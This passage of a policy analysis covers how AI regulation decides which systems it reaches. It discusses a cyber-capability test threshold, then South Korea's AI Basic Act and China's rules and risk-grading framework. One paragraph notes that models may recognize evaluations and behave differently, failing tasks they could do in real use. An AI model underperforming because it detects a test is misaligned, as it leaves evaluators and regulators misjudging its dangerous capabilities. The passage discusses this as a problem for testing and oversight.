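Under the proposed minimum, which does not depend on the dollar figures, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete The Last Ones at all, using a fixed setup and a budget of 100 million tokens. Without a set budget, a company could avoid this requirement by stopping the test early, because models did up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million and showed no sign of leveling off.

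The researchers would apply the rule only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the method they name, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so one lucky run would still be enough. Requiring two or three successes would be a simple fix.

The Last Ones has also quickly become less useful as a test since the proposal appeared in July. By December, two models had repeatedly solved a much harder range, so the minimum would still separate leading models from weak ones but could no longer rank the leaders. The researchers had planned for this by suggesting higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened networks. Zero Energy would be a natural test for breaking into hardened networks.

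### What a capability test can miss

A model's failure in a test is weaker evidence than its success. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 1 of 20 attempts. The chance that it fails ten test runs in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so testers would probably see no successes. A criminal could keep trying. At $100 a run, 20 attempts would cost $2,000, much less than a company's records may be worth. More test runs, larger budgets and better tools for the model would reduce this problem, but each makes testing more expensive.

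Models may also recognize tests. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, and they may recognize a test network because it has no staff or customers. A model that behaved differently for this reason could fail a task that it would complete in the real world. It could not fake a success, because the testers can check whether it took over the network. Regulators could treat a model as dangerous until its developer can rule the danger out, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they would then restrict some harmless models.

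Secrecy makes these problems harder to judge. AISI published its test conditions, so readers can decide how much the missing security team matters. If the NSA made a similar setup error, people outside the government might never find out, and a company could not tell whether its rivals had faced the same test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to take high-stakes claims about AI on "institutional faith". Officials could answer part of this criticism by publishing the rules, the number of runs and the results while keeping the test questions secret.

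The American test also covers only one ability. The think tank IAPS calls the focus on cyber capabilities understandable, but notes that the order does not list the factors that will determine whether a model is covered. A protein-design model like ESM3 cannot attack a network, so it would presumably score zero however well it designed toxins. Adding a biology test would not be straightforward. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to propose a number. Most tests measure a model's knowledge, and there are no agreed tests for some of the later, practical stages of an attack.

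Testers can also check only for dangers that someone has thought of, and they usually test one model at a time. A hiring model would get the same laboratory score whether one employer used it or three hundred did, so the test would not show that those employers were all rejecting the same applicants.

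## South Korea and China: rules that combine several triggers

The American cyber test checks one ability of one model, and each of the other triggers also misses something. An obvious remedy is to combine them. South Korea has put a list of uses, a compute threshold and a user count into one law, and China has proposed grading AI by use, ability and scale together. How much such rules cover depends on how they combine the triggers.

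### What "or" and "and" do

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI services. Of these, 100 serve a purpose on the government's list, 100 run on models above a compute threshold, and 20 do both. A law that applies to services meeting either condition covers 180 of them (100 + 100 − 20), while a law that requires both conditions covers 20.

Adding a condition with "or" can only widen the range of services a law covers, while adding one with "and" can only narrow it. The EU's parallel rules for uses and models work as an "or", because either set can apply without the other. California's SB 53 uses an "and" for its full duties, which depend on both compute and revenue. An "and" can be sensible because it keeps small companies out of rules meant for large ones, but it never extends a law to harms the law was missing.

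### South Korea's high-impact uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it has three tracks: transparency rules for generative and high-impact AI, safety rules for the largest models, and wider duties for high-impact AI. A system is covered if it meets the criteria for any one track. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system could fall under both the safety and high-impact rules.

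The definition of high-impact AI contains an "and". In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must also be used in one of these areas:

- energy supply, drinking water, nuclear materials and facilities, or transportation
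- health-care services or medical devices
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of students, from early childhood to secondary school

The South Korean government can add areas to the list by presidential decree, so in principle the list is easier to update than the EU's Annex III, whose eight areas are fixed.

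In practice the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the act, has made the list much narrower. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains that the ministry's guideline counts hiring tools as high-impact only if hiring is fully automated, and largely leaves out systems that keep a person involved in the decision. The ministry said that few uses apart from highly automated cars currently qualify. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that, according to the government, no domestic service qualified at the time. A program that ranks 500 applicants for a recruiter to review would probably be outside the Korean rules, whereas under the European Commission's draft guidelines the recruiter's review does not affect the program's classification.

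The guideline does not bind the courts, and some lawyers advise more caution. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), of the law firm Yoon & Yang, tells companies to look closely at any AI that significantly influences decisions about hiring, loans or medical care, even if the AI does not make the decisions itself. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reported a lawyer's complaint that it was still unclear which companies owed which duties.

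### Who counts as a user

A company must check in advance whether the AI it provides is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must have a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight and written records. Under the act, companies are also to "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but Park notes that there is no penalty for skipping this.

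Most of these duties protect "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. If a developer sells an employer a fully automated hiring tool and the employer uses it to reject an applicant, the ministry's interpretation makes the employer the user and the applicant only an "affected person". The developer then has no clear duty to protect the applicant, and the employer has no duties as a high-impact operator.

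Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, objects that "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect." He is also involved in the dispute, as a member of a presidential council that wants to amend the act, and he led the drafting of an early version of its proposals. His objection is still hard to answer, and the ministry recommends in its own guideline taking affected people into account in some cases, which suggests that officials have noticed the problem too.

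The distinction matters when employers share a tool and its errors. If the law protects the employer, a tool that gives ten employers the workers they want may look satisfactory, even though all ten reject the same people.

### Three conditions for the largest models

The safety duties have a compute trigger, but the government's decree attaches two more conditions to it. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a note by a Korean law firm, joins all three with "and":

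1. Training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
2. The system uses cutting-edge AI technology.
3. It is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. (In Park's account, an impact on life or physical safety also counts.)

A company with such a system has to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the minister.

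Park found in early 2026 that no Korean model reached 10^26 FLOP and that only a few American ones probably did. He cites Epoch AI's estimates of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. More models probably reach that threshold now, though some of the newer ones could still not meet the second or third condition.

The second condition can also remove models from coverage over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP may be cutting-edge when it comes out and ordinary two years later, even if far more people are using it by then. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is not covered, however capable it is, because it is below the compute threshold. The EU, by contrast, can designate a general-purpose model below its threshold.

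The Korean trigger is wider than its counterparts in one respect. It applies to AI systems in general, so a protein-design model doesn't have to count as "general-purpose" to be covered. But the largest version of ESM3 used only about a hundredth of the compute needed to meet the trigger, so this wider scope has had little practical effect so far.

### A user count with a small duty attached

The act does count users, for a different purpose. An AI company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

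- It had revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services.
- It averaged more than 1 million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year.
- It has been fined for ignoring a corrective order under the act.

A foreign company needs to meet only one of these conditions, so the rule covers many kinds of company. But the representative mostly deals with the ministry, such as by submitting safety results and asking whether a system is high-impact. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, South Korea's law does not require a company with 10 million daily users to study what happens when that many people rely on its product.

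Enforcement is light. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. Shin & Kim report that the ministry will not impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect, and will investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend this period.

Amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026 mainly promote the use of AI, particularly by public bodies. The presidential council has asked for more fundamental changes, including protection for people affected by AI rather than its users. It also wants the ministry to state that general-purpose models are not high-impact. Developers would then not be responsible for uses they can't control, but the statement would also confirm that a general-purpose model must meet all three conditions of the compute track before anyone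 is required to assess its wider risks.

### China's duty for services that can shape opinion

China has no single AI law. Park lists four sets of binding rules, each for a type of application: recommendation algorithms (in effect since March 2022), deepfakes and other synthetic media (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and the labeling of AI-generated content (September 2025).

China's rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. Under Article 17, providers of services that have "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilize people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, developers of large models must file before offering their products.

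The phrase about public opinion comes from 2018 internet rules, which cover forums, livestreams, chat groups and other channels for expressing opinions or organizing. The rules set no minimum number of users, but a provider has to repeat the assessment if its audience grows enough to significantly change the service's influence.

This trigger is unusual because it depends on how a service could affect society, regardless of its intended use. It therefore seems better suited to catching aggregate harm than a list of uses. But the assessment deals largely with control over information. Under the 2018 rules, it covers matters such as verifying users' identities, keeping logs and stopping the spread of illegal or harmful content. The generative AI rules do require providers to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy, so a chatbot that misleads millions of people about medicines would be covered.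 It is much less certain that anyone would measure the total harm, and the government decides what counts as a threat to public opinion.

### Grading by use, ability and scale

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers a broader range of risks, but it is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reports that China's national computer emergency response center developed the framework with research institutes and companies, and released it on September 15, 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a technical document of the country's cybersecurity standards committee.

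China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 proposes five risk levels, based on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* adds that the framework has a new category for the effects of mass adoption, including lost jobs, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education. Most of the laws in the earlier cases do not mention these aggregate harms.

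Suppose officials score a general chatbot from 1 to 5 on each of three factors, and it gets 2 for its uses, 3 for intelligence and 5 for scale. Its overall grade depends on whether one high score is enough, all three must be high, or the scores are combined in some other way.

| Rule for combining the scores | Overall level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 5 | Like "or": one high score is enough |
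| Take the average | 3.3 | A high score can offset a low one |
| Take the lowest score | 2 | Like "and": every score must be high |

The same chatbot could therefore end up near the top or the bottom of the scale. According to Geopolitechs, the framework is still "exploring" grading methods, so a company cannot yet treat its grade as settled. LexisNexis reports a separate, simpler proposal, under which either a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity or use by companies in specific industries would be enough to require filing for an AI system.

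China also has a national standard on the safety of generative AI services, which falls between the guidance and the binding rules. It took effect on November 1, 2025, according to the translation of Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The GB/T prefix in its number means that it is recommended rather than compulsory. Providers probably have good reason to follow it anyway, because the authorities that review their filings need criteria for judging them.

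China may adopt more binding rules. A group of scholars proposed a comprehensive AI law in 2024, though Park considered its adoption improbable. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which does not necessarily mean one comprehensive law. If legislators make risk grades binding, they will have to choose how to combine the factors, and that choice could matter more than the factors themselves.

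### One chatbot under both systems

A hypothetical chatbot of moderate ability took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its foreign developer has no office in South Korea and offers the chatbot to the public for any purpose. It has 2 million daily users in South Korea and 2 million in China.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: generative AI | Yes, because it generates text | Label the output, and tell users it is AI unless that is obvious |
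| South Korea: high-impact AI | Probably not, because the developer does not offer it for a listed use | Check in advance whether it is high-impact |
| South Korea: largest models | No, because its training compute is a twentieth of the threshold | Nothing |
| South Korea: foreign companies | Yes, because it has over 1 million daily users | Appoint a local representative |
| China: generative AI and labeling | Yes, because it is open to the public | Follow the rules on content, data, discrimination and labels |
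| China: public opinion | Almost certainly, because it can influence what many people think | Carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm |
| China: Framework 2.0 | Only as guidance | Nothing compulsory |

South Korea's four triggers lead to labels, a check and a representative. None requires the developer to examine the effect of 2 million people a day asking the same chatbot for advice. China's one broad trigger leads to a real assessment, though a fairly specific one.

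The Korean result is least certain if employers start using the chatbot to choose staff. Park notes that the ministry has not said whether the high-impact rules exclude general-purpose models. Even if the rules include them, the guideline would cover this use only if the hiring were fully automated.

Suppose an insurer gives a similar chatbot only to its own claims staff and then stops hiring trainees. Lee writes that using AI for internal work does not by itself bring a company under the Korean act. China's generative AI rules also exclude services not offered to the public. Framework 2.0 does mention job losses, but the insurer is free to ignore the framework.

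### Systems that each comply

Neither country clearly requires anyone to assess how separately compliant systems affect one another. The Korean safety duties concern the risks of a provider's own system. If three large models each passed their assessments but tended to make the same mistake, the minister could receive three accurate reports that don't mention the overlap. The high-impact duties also apply to each provider separately, and the employers or banks that could compare their results are mostly treated as users.

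Agents make this harder because they can act on other companies' systems without a person in between. The lawyer in Kim Dong-won's article also criticized the lack of procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when AI acts directly and causes an accident. Responsibility would be even harder to assign if two companies' agents caused the damage together.

China is slightly better placed to notice such problems. The first version of its framework, from 2024, warned that security flaws in a base model can pass to the products built on it. The authorities also hold filings from many providers, so they could look for models that many services share and test them for common errors. But under Article 17, each provider assesses its own service, so regulators would have to compare services on their own initiative.
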